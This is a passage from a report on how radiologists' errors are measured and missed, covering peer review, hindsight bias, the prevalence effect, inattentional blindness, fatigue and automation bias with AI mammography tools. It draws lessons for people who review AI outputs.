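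Real differences between radiologists can be much larger than that. *Interpretation of abdominal CT* (1997) reported error rates from 3.6% to 16.1% among five radiologists at one institution, and concluded that the reader's skill mattered most. A peer review scheme that records almost no errors could easily miss such differences. Similarly, a team that spot-checks AI outputs and finds one serious error in every 200 would need thousands of checks to tell whether a new version of the system was better.

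### What blinded rereading finds

The contrast with blinded rereading is greatest for CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. In the 2010 rereading study that Brady cites, specialists had major disagreements with 26% of their colleagues' reports and 32% of their own. Hani Abujudeh, who led the study, also co-wrote RADPEER's 2009 scoring paper.

The specialists disagreed with themselves at least as often as with their colleagues, so much of the 26% must reflect variation in how the same radiologist reads the same images. The figure is not the share of reports that were wrong. But the same variation was present in the reports that RADPEER reviewers scored, and the reviewers recorded hardly any of it.

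*“Concordance” Revisited* examined 119 reports by trainees on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, all of which had been judged in an ordinary check to agree with the final report. On reappraisal, abdominal radiologists gave 18% of them a score of 3 or 4, emergency doctors 31%, and internal medicine doctors 14%. The radiologists' scores show that a record of agreement can hide many differences that specialists consider serious. But 18% is not an estimate of what RADPEER misses, because trainees probably make more mistakes than the radiologists in RADPEER.

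### Why peer reviewers disagree so rarely

Part of the gap comes from differences in the cases reviewed. O'Keeffe and colleagues point out that most disagreements concern missed findings, so disagreements are rarer when most images are normal. Their trial also left out CT and MRI, where disagreements are more common. RADPEER's published totals combine all kinds of examination, so we can't tell how much of the gap would remain for abdominal CT alone.

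The choice of cases may also affect the disagreement rate, because radiologists who are short of time often skip the review, probably most often for complicated cases. But random selection does not seem to raise the rate much. In *Disagreement in interpretation* (2004), a group practice in Dallas had radiologists read 2% of its daily cases a second time, 6,703 in all. O'Keeffe and colleagues give its disagreement rate as 3.5%, about the same as RADPEER's. In Edmonton, where software chose the cases at random, the rate was lower, although the 10 reviewers left about a quarter of their assigned cases unscored and one left 74% unscored.

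Seeing the first report could make a reviewer less likely to disagree, as it may in breast screening. But disagreement does not necessarily fall to RADPEER's level. Geijer and Geijer describe a study of abdominal CT in which second readers who could see the first report still found discrepancies in 17% of cases, though only 3% of cases led to a change of treatment.

There is more direct evidence that reviewers are lenient. RADPEER reviewers know whose report they are scoring, as PSQH's *Radiology* notes, and some people attribute the low rates to reluctance to criticise colleagues. O'Keeffe and colleagues cite a study of written comments on reports scored 1, which means full agreement. Some of the comments contained criticisms that should have led to a 2. At one institution, the share of 2s varied between radiologists from 0% to 7.3%.

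Reviewers from outside the group seem to be stricter. The American Medical Foundation's *Image Interpretation Discrepancy Rates Measured by External Peer Review* (2013) reports significant errors in 3–4% of examinations, up to 10 times the rate from internal RADPEER reviews. The foundation conducts such reviews, so it has an interest in the result, and departments that ask for an outside review may already suspect a problem. Still, its figure is close to the 3.0% from the University of Texas review. The outside reviewers could probably also see the original reports, and if so, anchoring cannot explain why they found so many more errors than colleagues did.

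Peer review also differs from blinded reading because reviewers decide whether a report is acceptable, not what they would have written themselves. They can therefore easily accept a decision that they would not have made. The Edmonton reviewers scored 385 mammograms and disagreed with none of the reports. In English breast screening, two readers who judge separately disagree about recall for roughly 3% of women, which would be about 12 in 385. The comparison is rough because the two services differ and some of the Edmonton mammograms may not have been for screening.

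People who review AI outputs have no colleague to offend, so they may be less lenient than RADPEER reviewers. But like those reviewers, they usually have little time, see mostly sound work, and ask whether the answer in front of them is acceptable. If they approve 99% of outputs, that does not mean 99% are correct. To estimate accuracy better, someone could do a small random sample of the tasks without seeing the AI's answers, then compare the results.

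### Disagreement about what counts as serious

Comparisons between these studies are rough because "major", "significant" and "discrepant" have no fixed meaning. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, consultants found discrepancies in 14.5% of trainees' reports, but discrepancies they called major in only 1.8%. The trainees' error rate is therefore about eight times higher if every discrepancy counts as an error than if only major ones do.

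Radiologists apply the same scoring scale very differently. For *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings* (2012), 21 specialists scored the same 25 cases on the RADPEER scale. The researchers removed the names and the original reports and told the specialists what each discrepancy was, so the specialists only had to judge how serious it was. O'Keeffe and colleagues report that agreement was between 0.11 and 0.20 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A single score is therefore a poor measure of an error, and if one hospital records more serious disagreements than another, the difference could come entirely from who did the scoring.

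### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is people's tendency, once they know an outcome, to believe wrongly that they would have predicted it. In radiology, it makes a missed finding look more obvious than it was. The clearest demonstration is Harvey (1993), *Previous Mammograms in Patients with Impalpable Breast-Carcinoma*, a study of 152 earlier mammograms from women whose cancers nobody could feel. Reviewers saw signs of cancer on 41% of the mammograms when they didn't know the outcome and on 75% when they did. So nearly half of the cancers "visible in retrospect" were visible only to reviewers who already knew about them.

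The retrospective figure is even higher for lung cancer. Brady lists a 1983 study in which reviewers looked back at earlier films and could see 90% of the cancers that X-ray screening had later found. In one patient, the cancer was visible 53 months before anyone reported it. Without a blinded comparison, nobody can say how many of these cancers a careful reader should have caught.

The bias matters most when somebody has to decide who was at fault. Expert witnesses in malpractice cases know the outcome, and once they have pointed out a tumour, a jury can see it too. Brady quotes a Wisconsin appeals court, which held that a radiologist can take reasonable care and still miss an abnormality that radiologists would, on average, have found.

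RADPEER reviewers also have hindsight, because they are looking at a newer scan. If it shows a large tumour, they know where to look on the old one. They should therefore find more errors than a blinded reader would, which makes their low rates more striking. Hindsight could also affect the score, since a miss that was understandable at the time may look like one any radiologist should have avoided.

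An organisation that investigates a harmful AI error faces the same difficulty in deciding whether the person who approved the output was careless. A fairer test is to mix the faulty output with sound ones, give the set to several reviewers who know nothing of the incident, and count how many catch the error. Asking colleagues who already know the output is faulty will not settle the question.

### From scores to peer learning

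In 2015 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, recommended in a report that diagnostic errors be discussed openly and without punishment. A group led by David Larson of Stanford, another author of RADPEER's 2009 scoring paper, then applied the idea to radiology. Health Imaging reported that the group wanted to phase out scoring in favor of "peer learning", in which radiologists discuss one another's cases to improve.

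Donnelly, Larson and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Suggestions on How to Move From Peer Review to Peer Learning*, describe how this worked in their four unrelated practices. Radiologists submit cases they think others could learn from. They come across these when a surgeon or pathologist finds something different from the report, when a referring doctor asks a question or complains, or when they look at an older scan. They label each case a "learning opportunity" or a "great call", meaning a correct diagnosis that another radiologist could well have missed. The radiologist who wrote the report receives confidential feedback, and every month or two the group discusses the most useful cases without names.

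The practices dropped numerical scores. Donnelly and colleagues recall that meetings about scored cases often turned into arguments about the score, leaving little time to discuss how to prevent the error. The practices also keep the cases out of performance evaluations, because people are less willing to share mistakes that could count against them. A separate process deals with radiologists whose work may be unsafe. The four authors disagreed about random checks. Some of their institutions had stopped doing them or were considering it, because the checks rarely found serious errors, while others thought they were good at catching problems such as inappropriate follow-up advice.

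There is little evidence that either approach reduces errors. Larson, Broder and colleagues (2020), in *Transitioning From Peer Review to Peer Learning*, state that almost 20 years of scoring had not been shown to have a meaningful effect on radiologists' performance, or to measure it validly. But the case for peer learning in the 2018 article is, as its authors acknowledge, anecdotal. Radiologists preferred it in departmental surveys, the conferences were popular, and the number of submitted cases rose over time. (Scored review was not unpopular everywhere. In Edmonton, 88% of the 57 radiologists whose reports were reviewed considered it worthwhile, and 26% said that it had prompted them to read up on a subject or attend a course.)

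Peer learning also makes it harder to find out whether errors are falling. Donnelly and colleagues take a rise in submissions as a sign of trust, but it could equally mean that radiologists are making more mistakes. Submitted cases can't be turned into an error rate because they aren't a random sample. Scored review is meant to produce a rate, but reviewers find so few of the errors that the result is not much use. A team that reviews AI outputs could collect instructive errors from anyone who notices one, and separately estimate the error rate from a random sample that people judge blind.

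### Accreditation rules in 2026

Accreditation helped keep scoring in place. The ACR accredits imaging facilities, and Diagnostic Imaging's *ACR’s facility accreditation rules add MD peer review* reported that the ACR would require applicants to use RADPEER. The ACR later accepted peer learning as well, but participants at a 2020 meeting complained that the rules did not specifically mention it. According to ACR's *Accreditations for Peer learning New Pathway*, the omission made managers reluctant to switch. The ACR then added a separate peer learning pathway, announced in 2021.

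The ACR rules in force in mid-2026 let a facility choose between a scored pathway and a peer learning pathway. Under the scored pathway, a second doctor must interpret randomly selected examinations that represent each radiologist's usual work, and the facility must compile statistics for each radiologist. It can use RADPEER, a commercial product or its own scheme. Under the peer learning pathway, the facility needs a written policy that sets participation targets and keeps the cases out of individual performance evaluations. Each year it must document how many cases radiologists submitted, how many radiologists met their targets, and what improvements followed. Neither pathway requires a facility to show that its radiologists are making fewer errors.

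In 2026 the ACR also announced RADPEER QI, a replacement for RADPEER that combines scored reviews with tools for peer learning. In December it launched an accreditation programme for facilities that use AI (Imaging Technology News, *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program*, 2026). The programme will assess how facilities govern, deploy and monitor their AI systems, starting with 10 pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*, 2026). Ben Wandtke, who became head of the ACR's quality and safety commission that year, told the ACR that monitoring AI tools was not enough, and that the next step was to define meaningful measures of performance and improve how radiologists and AI work together.

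## Rare and unexpected findings, 2005–2024

Radiologists mostly see cases with nothing wrong when they score a colleague's reports or read screening mammograms. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues reported that people can miss more of what they are looking for simply because it is rare. Volunteers searched cluttered pictures that imitated X-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) describes this as a fourfold rise. The pattern is now called the prevalence effect.

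Part of the effect in such experiments may come from a habit of pressing the "no" button. After dozens of pictures with no target, people start to press it before they have finished looking, and they correct some of these mistakes if they can take back their last answer. It was therefore unclear whether the effect also occurred among experts at work.

### The same mammograms in the clinic and in a test

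For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 100 mammograms with invented names to the daily screening work of an American hospital. Half of them showed cancer. The researchers spread them over nine months, so cancers rose only from about 0.3% to about 1% of the cases read by the hospital's 14 breast radiologists. Each added mammogram went to one radiologist. Nine months after the last one, six of these radiologists read all 100 in a single session, knowing it was a study.

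The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the test. They recalled 20% of the healthy women in the clinic and 27% in the test, a difference that could be due to chance. The 15 cancers missed in the clinic were visible. In the test, all six readers found seven of them, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

The researchers had included some mammograms that radiologists had originally passed as normal, so the 30% is not the hospital's usual miss rate. The two settings also differed in more than prevalence. In the test, a needless recall harmed nobody, and the readers took nearly two minutes per case, compared with an average of 33 to 48 seconds in European programmes. Evans and colleagues reply that they would expect radiologists to have tried harder with what they took to be real patients. They add that a cleaner experiment is impractical, because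 radiologists would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer, and a laboratory test at 1% prevalence would require them to read thousands of normal mammograms.

A stricter criterion doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. The radiologists' ability to tell cancers from healthy tissue, measured by d′, was about 1.8 in the test and 1.4 in the clinic. If only their criterion had changed, misses would have risen from 12% to about 17% as false positives fell from 27% to 20%, but misses rose to 30%. This estimate is rough because there were 50 cancers and 50 healthy cases, but a real loss of ability would make sense if readers also search less when they expect to find nothing. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews eye-tracking studies of simulated baggage screening, which found that people looked at fewer objects when targets were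 rare and were quicker to answer that there was no target.

### Why an earlier study found no effect

Two years before Wolfe's experiment, David Gur and colleagues looked for a prevalence effect in radiology and found none. Fourteen readers rated how confident they were that chest images showed each of several abnormalities, at five levels of prevalence. For lung nodules, prevalence ranged from 2% to 21%. The area under the ROC curve did not change significantly with prevalence.

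That result is compatible with a rise in misses. If a reader becomes less suspicious of every image by the same amount, some cancers fall below the threshold for recall, but the area under the curve stays the same because it depends only on how the images are ranked.

In a later reanalysis, *The prevalence effect in a laboratory environment*, Gur's group found that readers' average confidence that a nodule was present rose as nodules became rarer, from 15 to 20 for images without one and from 53 to 58 for images with one. The gap between the two averages barely changed, which fits the stable area under the curve. With a fixed threshold for recall, these higher ratings would have produced fewer misses at low prevalence, not more. The study shows that prevalence can shift ratings without changing accuracy, but it is not evidence that low prevalence makes radiologists miss disease.

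Feedback may help explain the different directions. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched for the same kind of target at low and at medium prevalence. On average, the criterion was 1.8 standard deviations stricter at low prevalence, a very large effect, while d′ did not change reliably. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. The shift was much larger in experiments where people were told after every picture whether they had been right. At low prevalence, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was no target, so people learn to expect none.

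Without feedback, the criterion can loosen instead. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment by Levari and others in which people sorted dots on a scale from blue to purple. When blue dots became rare and participants got no feedback, they began to call purplish dots blue. In search tasks, by contrast, a lack of feedback has usually weakened the prevalence effect without reversing it. In one such task, experts looking for cancerous blood cells became stricter at low prevalence when they got feedback but showed no significant shift without it.

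The average of 1.8 is probably too high, though the direction of the shift is less doubtful. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, a common sign that weak results went unpublished, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

Radiologists get little immediate feedback and may not learn of a missed cancer for years. For people who review AI outputs, the timing of feedback varies more. A programmer whose tests run within minutes quickly learns that most of the code is fine, and may become too trusting. Someone who checks AI-written summaries and never gets feedback on them could, like the people sorting dots, start to treat trivial flaws as errors.

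### What an ideal reader would do

A reader who becomes stricter when disease is rare is not necessarily making a mistake. Consider an ideal reader who knows the prevalence and chooses the criterion that keeps the total cost of errors as low as possible. In the simplest version of signal detection theory, this reader's miss rate is

Φ( ln[(1 − p) / (p × w)] / d′ − d′/2 )

where p is the prevalence, w is how many times worse a miss is than a false positive, and Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into the share of the curve below it.

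If d′ = 2 and both errors are equally bad (w = 1), the logarithm is zero at 50% prevalence, and the reader misses Φ(−1), or 16%, of the targets. At 10% prevalence, the logarithm is 2.2 and the reader misses Φ(0.1), or 54%. At 1%, it is 4.6 and the reader misses Φ(1.3), or 90%.

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss relative to a false positive | Targets missed | False positives among healthy cases | Errors of both kinds per 1,000 cases |
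|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 16% | 16% | 159 |
| 10% | 1 | 54% | 1.8% | 70 |
| 1% | 1 | 90% | 0.05% | 10 |
| 1% | 99 | 16% | 16% | 159 |

At 1% prevalence, a reader who only wants to make as few errors as possible does best with a criterion that misses 90% of the targets. This produces 10 errors per 1,000 cases, whereas the criterion that was best at 50% prevalence would produce 159, nearly all of them false positives. The last row shows that if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false positive, that weight exactly offsets the rarity of targets, so the ideal reader returns to the criterion for 50% prevalence and misses 16% of them.

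Real readers shift their criterion much less than the ideal. Between 50% and 1% prevalence, the ideal criterion moves by ln 99 divided by d′, whatever weight the reader gives to misses, as long as that weight is the same in both settings. The radiologists in the hospital study had a d′ of about 1.8 in the test, so the ideal shift was about 2.6, which would have raised their misses from 12% to 92%. Their criterion moved by about 0.4. They may have brought clinical habits into the test, and people may also adjust too little in general. The smaller shift is better for patients, since a missed cancer is far worse than a needless recall.

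The same arithmetic applies to a person reviewing an AI system that improves. Suppose 10% of the system's outputs contain an error, and the reviewer behaves like the ideal reader with equal costs. Of 1,000 outputs, 100 are wrong, and the reviewer catches 46 and misses 54. If a better version makes errors in only 1% of its outputs, the reviewer catches one of the 10 and misses nine. Users are much better off, with nine bad outputs instead of 54, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the system, and the review has become almost worthless. A real reviewer's catch rate would probably fall less than this as the reviewer became more reluctant to flag errors. But the remaining errors may also be subtler than those eliminated, which would lower d′.

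An organisation can ask its reviewers to treat a missed error as 99 times worse than a false alarm, but it has to accept many false alarms as a result. At d′ = 2 and an error rate of 1%, a reviewer checking 1,000 outputs would catch about eight of the 10 errors and send back 157 sound outputs. Reviewers are unlikely to keep doing this if their managers also judge them on speed or on how rarely they delay work.

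### Rare kinds of target

How often each kind of target appears may matter more than overall prevalence. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in an airport-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They spotted 27% of these ultra-rare items, compared with 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Some of the gap could be lack of practice, since players may not know what an item looks like if they have hardly ever seen it. Mitroff and Biggs cite a similarly rare target in mammography, architectural distortion, which is a sign of possible cancer and appears in fewer than 0.05% of cases. A reviewer who reliably catches an AI system's usual mistakes may still miss a kind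 that it makes once in several thousand outputs.

The prevalence effect has been hard to remove. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list the attempts that failed. It did not help to show people which parts of a picture they had not yet looked at, to show them half of the items at a time, or to make them wait before answering. (Planting known targets among the real cases has worked better, mainly for targets that resemble the planted ones.)

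In one of the failures, researchers asked people to pick the item that looked most like the target, instead of saying whether a target was there. The effect vanished, and people often picked the actual target. When a second team also asked whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect came back. So people could often find the target and still decide it wasn't one, as radiologists do with many of the nodules they miss. Asking a reviewer to name the most doubtful claim in an AI-written text might help them find errors, but somebody still has to decide whether the claim is wrong.

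### Findings that nobody was looking for

Cancers are rare on screening mammograms, but readers know to look for them. Readers also miss things they had no reason to expect. Inattentional blindness means failing to notice something unexpected but fully visible while concentrating on another task. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) mentions a patient who had a 15 cm piece of catheter in their body for 12 years, although doctors had several chances to see it on X-rays and CT scans.

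In the best-known test of unexpected findings in radiology, published in 2013, Trafton Drew and two colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search five lung CT scans for nodules. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the 24 did not report it, and more than half of those 20 had looked directly at it. The researchers also tested 25 people without medical training, all of whom missed it. In a later online survey, only 34 of 699 anaesthetists and trainees reported a gorilla's head hidden in the shadow of the heart on a chest X-ray.

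The gorilla had no bearing on a patient's health, and radiologists have learned to ignore such shapes. Lauren Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in 2021 with real abnormalities. Fifty radiologists searched seven chest CT scans for lung nodules, and the last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three did not report the mass, and 15 did not report the lymph nodes. Neither years of experience nor the number of chest scans read each week predicted who would miss them. In a follow-up, the researchers asked 30 radiologists to look for a wider range of abnormalities in the same scans, and only 3% missed the mass and 10% the lymph nodes. The instruction to search for nodules therefore seems to have caused most of the misses in the first group, at least for the mass.

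Hults and colleagues define inattentional blindness more strictly. Radiologists know that they should report anything important, so a breast mass is not wholly unexpected, and a radiologist who notices the lymph nodes may start to look for more. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, though it makes no difference to the patient. Conscientiousness and performance on attention tests predict who will miss rare but expected targets, so an employer could select for both. However, a meta-analysis of 38 articles found little evidence that cognitive tests predict who notices the unexpected.

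Experience does not reliably prevent people from missing unexpected objects either. In a simulated traffic stop, 33% of experienced police officers failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with 58% of trainees. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (2023) reports that basketball players were also better than novices at noticing a person in a gorilla suit in a film of a ball game, but according to its subtitle, expertise can make the problem worse.

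A narrow task does not always make people miss abnormalities elsewhere in the image. In another experiment by Williams and colleagues, 37 radiologists read abdominal CT scans after being told that the patients were donating either a liver or a kidney. They searched that organ more thoroughly than the other, but did not find a significantly larger share of its abnormalities. Overall, they found only 44% of the abnormalities. Knowing which organ was being donated may have had little effect on what they found because radiologists normally look for abnormalities throughout the abdomen when reading such scans.

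Hults and colleagues also describe a study closer to ordinary work, which used MRI scans of 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 of the patients. Two radiologists asked to look for that type of lesion missed them in an average of 4.5 patients. They learned from the request what to look for, but also that they were likely to find it, so prevalence may account for some of the improvement.

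Hults and colleagues suggest a further review by someone with a different task, for whom the unexpected finding would be an expected one. This also applies to AI outputs. A reviewer checking the citations in a long report, like a radiologist looking for nodules, could verify every citation without noticing that the report answers the wrong question. A second person with the same checklist may well miss the problem too. Someone who reads the report only to see whether it does what the client asked for is more likely to notice.

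### Long reading sessions

Laboratory studies of vigilance gave researchers another reason to worry about screening, because people watching for rare signals detected fewer of them as time went on. But *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in those studies were fleeting, so a moment's inattention was enough to miss one. A mammogram, by contrast, stays on the screen until the reader moves on.

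In English breast screening, the two readers of a batch of mammograms often work through it in the same order. If both tire towards the end, the same women get two tired readings. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, JAMA, 2016) reports a trial that tested whether readers' performance declines over a batch in routine screening. The trial randomly assigned batches to have the second reading in the same order as the first or in a different one. It covered 1,194,147 women at 46 centres.

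| | Different order | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Women with a cancer found | 0.88% | 0.87% |
| Women recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Cases on which the readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but the trial was large enough for that result to be informative. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in the cancer detection rate ran from a loss of 0.02 percentage points to a gain of 0.04, so changing the order is unlikely to find more than about 5% more cancers. By comparison, two readers find around 8–10% more cancers than a single reader.

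The median batch held only 35 women, though, which takes 19 to 28 minutes to read at the usual European speed. A trial that compares two orders also cannot show directly how a reader's performance changes over time. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues examined that in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (PNAS, 2024), using the work of 360 readers who had examined mammograms from more than a million women. As a session went on, readers became faster and recalled fewer healthy women, with no significant change in sensitivity. Their accuracy improved, whereas the vigilance experiments had led people to expect it to decline.

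Perhaps readers need time to settle into a batch. They may also stop or take a break when they feel tired, which volunteers in a vigilance experiment cannot do. The result comes from a short, uniform task with one main question per image, so it is of little use for predicting performance in the tenth hour of a hospital shift. The evidence on such late hours, such as the late perceptual errors in Patel and colleagues' collection, is weaker but less reassuring.

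Reviewing hundreds of short, similar AI answers is close to reading a batch of mammograms, and the English results give no reason to expect that reviewers will miss more after half an hour. Reviewing long reports or large code changes all day is closer to the hospital shift. A team can check whether its reviewers miss more as the day goes on by giving them outputs in random order and comparing how many errors they catch early and late. Otherwise, a late decline might only mean that reviewers leave the hardest cases until last.

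## What readers do when the AI is wrong, 2019–2026

The deep-learning systems that replaced CAD can read mammograms about as well as radiologists, so a reader who works with one will see few serious mistakes. These mistakes, like cancers in ordinary screening, are hard to study because they are rare. Researchers have therefore mostly built test sets in which the AI is wrong far more often than in a clinic. Some made up the AI's advice, while others picked cases that a real system had got wrong.

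### Wrong advice after a run of right advice

The first clear measurement came in 2023 from Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system, although no such system existed. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

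| Radiologists | Number | Ratings correct when the advice was correct | Ratings correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82% | 46% |

The experiment compared mammograms read with correct AI advice to mammograms read with wrong advice. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that the researchers acknowledged the lack of a condition without AI as a limitation. The 60-point gap for the inexperienced group therefore combines the harm from wrong advice, the help from correct advice, and any difference in difficulty between the two sets of mammograms.

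Whether AI advice helps overall depends partly on how accurate the radiologist would be without it. Suppose an inexperienced radiologist working alone would rate 70% of mammograms correctly. Correct advice then raises accuracy by 10 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 50, so the advice helps overall only if fewer than about one suggestion in six is wrong. If the same radiologist would rate only 50% correctly alone, the gain and the loss are both about 30 points, and the advice helps as long as fewer than half of the suggestions are wrong.

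The researchers also counted any category other than the correct one as wrong, so a wrong rating in this experiment was not necessarily a missed cancer. Some wrong ratings might have made little difference to the patient.

### False alarms and missed cancers

Automation bias can lead to errors of commission and errors of omission. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, define the first as accepting a wrong output without checking it and the second as overlooking a problem because the system did not flag it. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) instead defines commission as calling a healthy woman's mammogram cancerous and omission as calling a cancer normal. The two sets of definitions give much the same result for software that only marks suspicious spots. They differ when the system rates every case, because a reader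 who accepts a false "normal" is following an explicit answer, which is commission under the first set but omission under the second. In AI-written text, accepting an invented fact would be an error of commission, and failing to notice that an important fact is missing would be an error of omission.

*MDEF-AI* argues that a missing alert is especially risky because it gives clinicians nothing to evaluate and reassures them more the more they trust the system. As with CAD, the reassurance is partly justified. If 5 in 1,000 women have cancer, and the AI leaves unmarked 10% of the women with cancer and 70% of those without, cancer is seven times rarer than usual among the unmarked cases. The prevalence effect may therefore lead readers to miss more cancers in those cases.

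*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake with a commercial product. Ten readers from England's national screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with AI, which marked every area that it scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. Forty of the mammograms were from women with cancer, and the AI had missed 14 of these cancers. The other 20 were from healthy women, and the AI had wrongly marked 14 of them.

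| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity on the 14 cancers that the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Specificity on the 14 healthy women whom the AI marked | 21% | 39% |

These are medians, so a typical reader recalled 10 of the 14 missed cancers without AI and five or six with it. A typical reader also cleared three of the 14 healthy women without AI and five or six with it.

Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers made 0.44 fixations a second with AI, compared with 0.47 without it. On false alarms, their fixations were slightly shorter with AI (0.54 seconds against 0.56). AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the shorter fixations for missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract reports them for false alarms. Correct suggestions did not change how the readers looked at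 the images.

*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) suggests that readers overlooked cancers because they searched less. But the change in search was very small. Readers spent about 25 seconds on a mammogram without marks, and the difference over that time was less than one fixation. (People normally make about four fixations a second, so the study's measure must leave out many of the shorter ones.) Such a small change seems unlikely to explain most of a 32-point fall in sensitivity. Readers may have looked at many of these cancers and dismissed them, as radiologists do with most of the lung nodules they miss on chest X-rays.

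Specificity rose on the false alarms, which is also surprising because a false mark should make a reader more likely to recall a healthy woman. One explanation is that the software showed a score with each mark. In an example that AuntMinnie describes, the AI marked three places on a healthy woman's mammogram, two with a score of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the 10 readers had recalled her without AI, but only two did with it. A reader who was already worried about one of these places could reasonably take a score of 35 out of 100 as reassurance, so some of the "false alarms" may have helped readers decide correctly not to recall.

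Alternatively, the readers may have been less willing to recall anyone in the second round. By the signal detection formula, a change in criterion large enough to explain the result on the false alarms would also reduce sensitivity on the missed cancers from 71% to about 51%, which is more than half of the observed fall. Because all the readers worked without AI first, the study cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes between the rounds. Memory of the first round is an unlikely cause, since remembering a suspicious mammogram should make a reader more likely to recall it again.

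A larger experiment suggests that AI can make readers less willing to recall women from a test set. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, first without AI and later with it. They discussed cases before deciding, as they would in a screening programme.

| | Original screening | Test without AI | Test with AI |
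|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61% | 81% | 75% |
| Specificity | 98% | 67% | 86% |

With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had missed without it, so they found 23 fewer overall. But they wrongly recalled 53 healthy women, down from 124, and their d′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.75. The researchers had set up the AI to perform like a radiologist in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. The AI seems to have moved the radiologists back towards their usual criterion for recall after a test with many cancers had made them more suspicious.

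A fall in sensitivity in a test set rich in cancers therefore does not by itself show that the AI misled readers. But Taib and colleagues measured a much larger fall, and for cancers that the AI had missed. Some of that 32-point fall is probably due to automation bias, but the figure is not a reliable estimate of the effect in a clinic.

Even with AI, a typical reader recalled eight or nine of the 14 healthy women whom the AI had marked, although Hall's article calls false alarms "comparatively low-risk" and praises the readers' specificity. False marks also take time to check. Mammograms with four or more marks took a median of 34 seconds to read, 9 seconds longer than those with none.

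As with CAD, the net effect on a screening programme depends on how often the software misses cancers. In the test, the AI missed 35% of the cancers. If a product missed 10%, a gain of 3.6 points on the cancers it marked would cancel out a 32-point fall on the rest.

### A reader who added almost nothing

Averages can hide large differences between readers. In the eye-tracking study by Matsumoto and colleagues, three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays in sessions with and without boxes that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers placed the boxes to give a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%, and told the radiologists those figures. Twelve of the images showed a nodule but had no box even in the session with boxes. One radiologist read eight of these 12 correctly in the session without boxes but only two in the session with them. The other two radiologists improved slightly with boxes,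 from seven to eight and from five to seven.

The radiologist who did so badly on those 12 images did better overall with the boxes than without them. Sensitivity rose from 79% to 81%, and specificity from 63% to 82%. But the results with boxes were almost the same as the 80% that the boxes alone would have achieved. This radiologist was also the fastest, spending about 5 seconds on an image with a correct box, compared with 13 to 15 seconds for the other two.

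AI improved this radiologist's overall accuracy, but an organisation that measured only that would not see that it was paying for human review that added little to the AI's own answers. The same could happen with a reviewer who approves nearly everything a fairly accurate AI writes. The organisation could detect the problem by comparing the reviewer's final accuracy with the AI's accuracy alone.

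### When the AI guides the search well

Readers also search differently when the AI is mostly right, and they can make better decisions as a result. In 2025, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues reported on 12 radiologists who read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer (*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*). The researchers did not alter the AI's output or choose cases that it had got wrong.

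| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Reading time | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds |
| Share of the breast covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time spent looking at the cancer | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |

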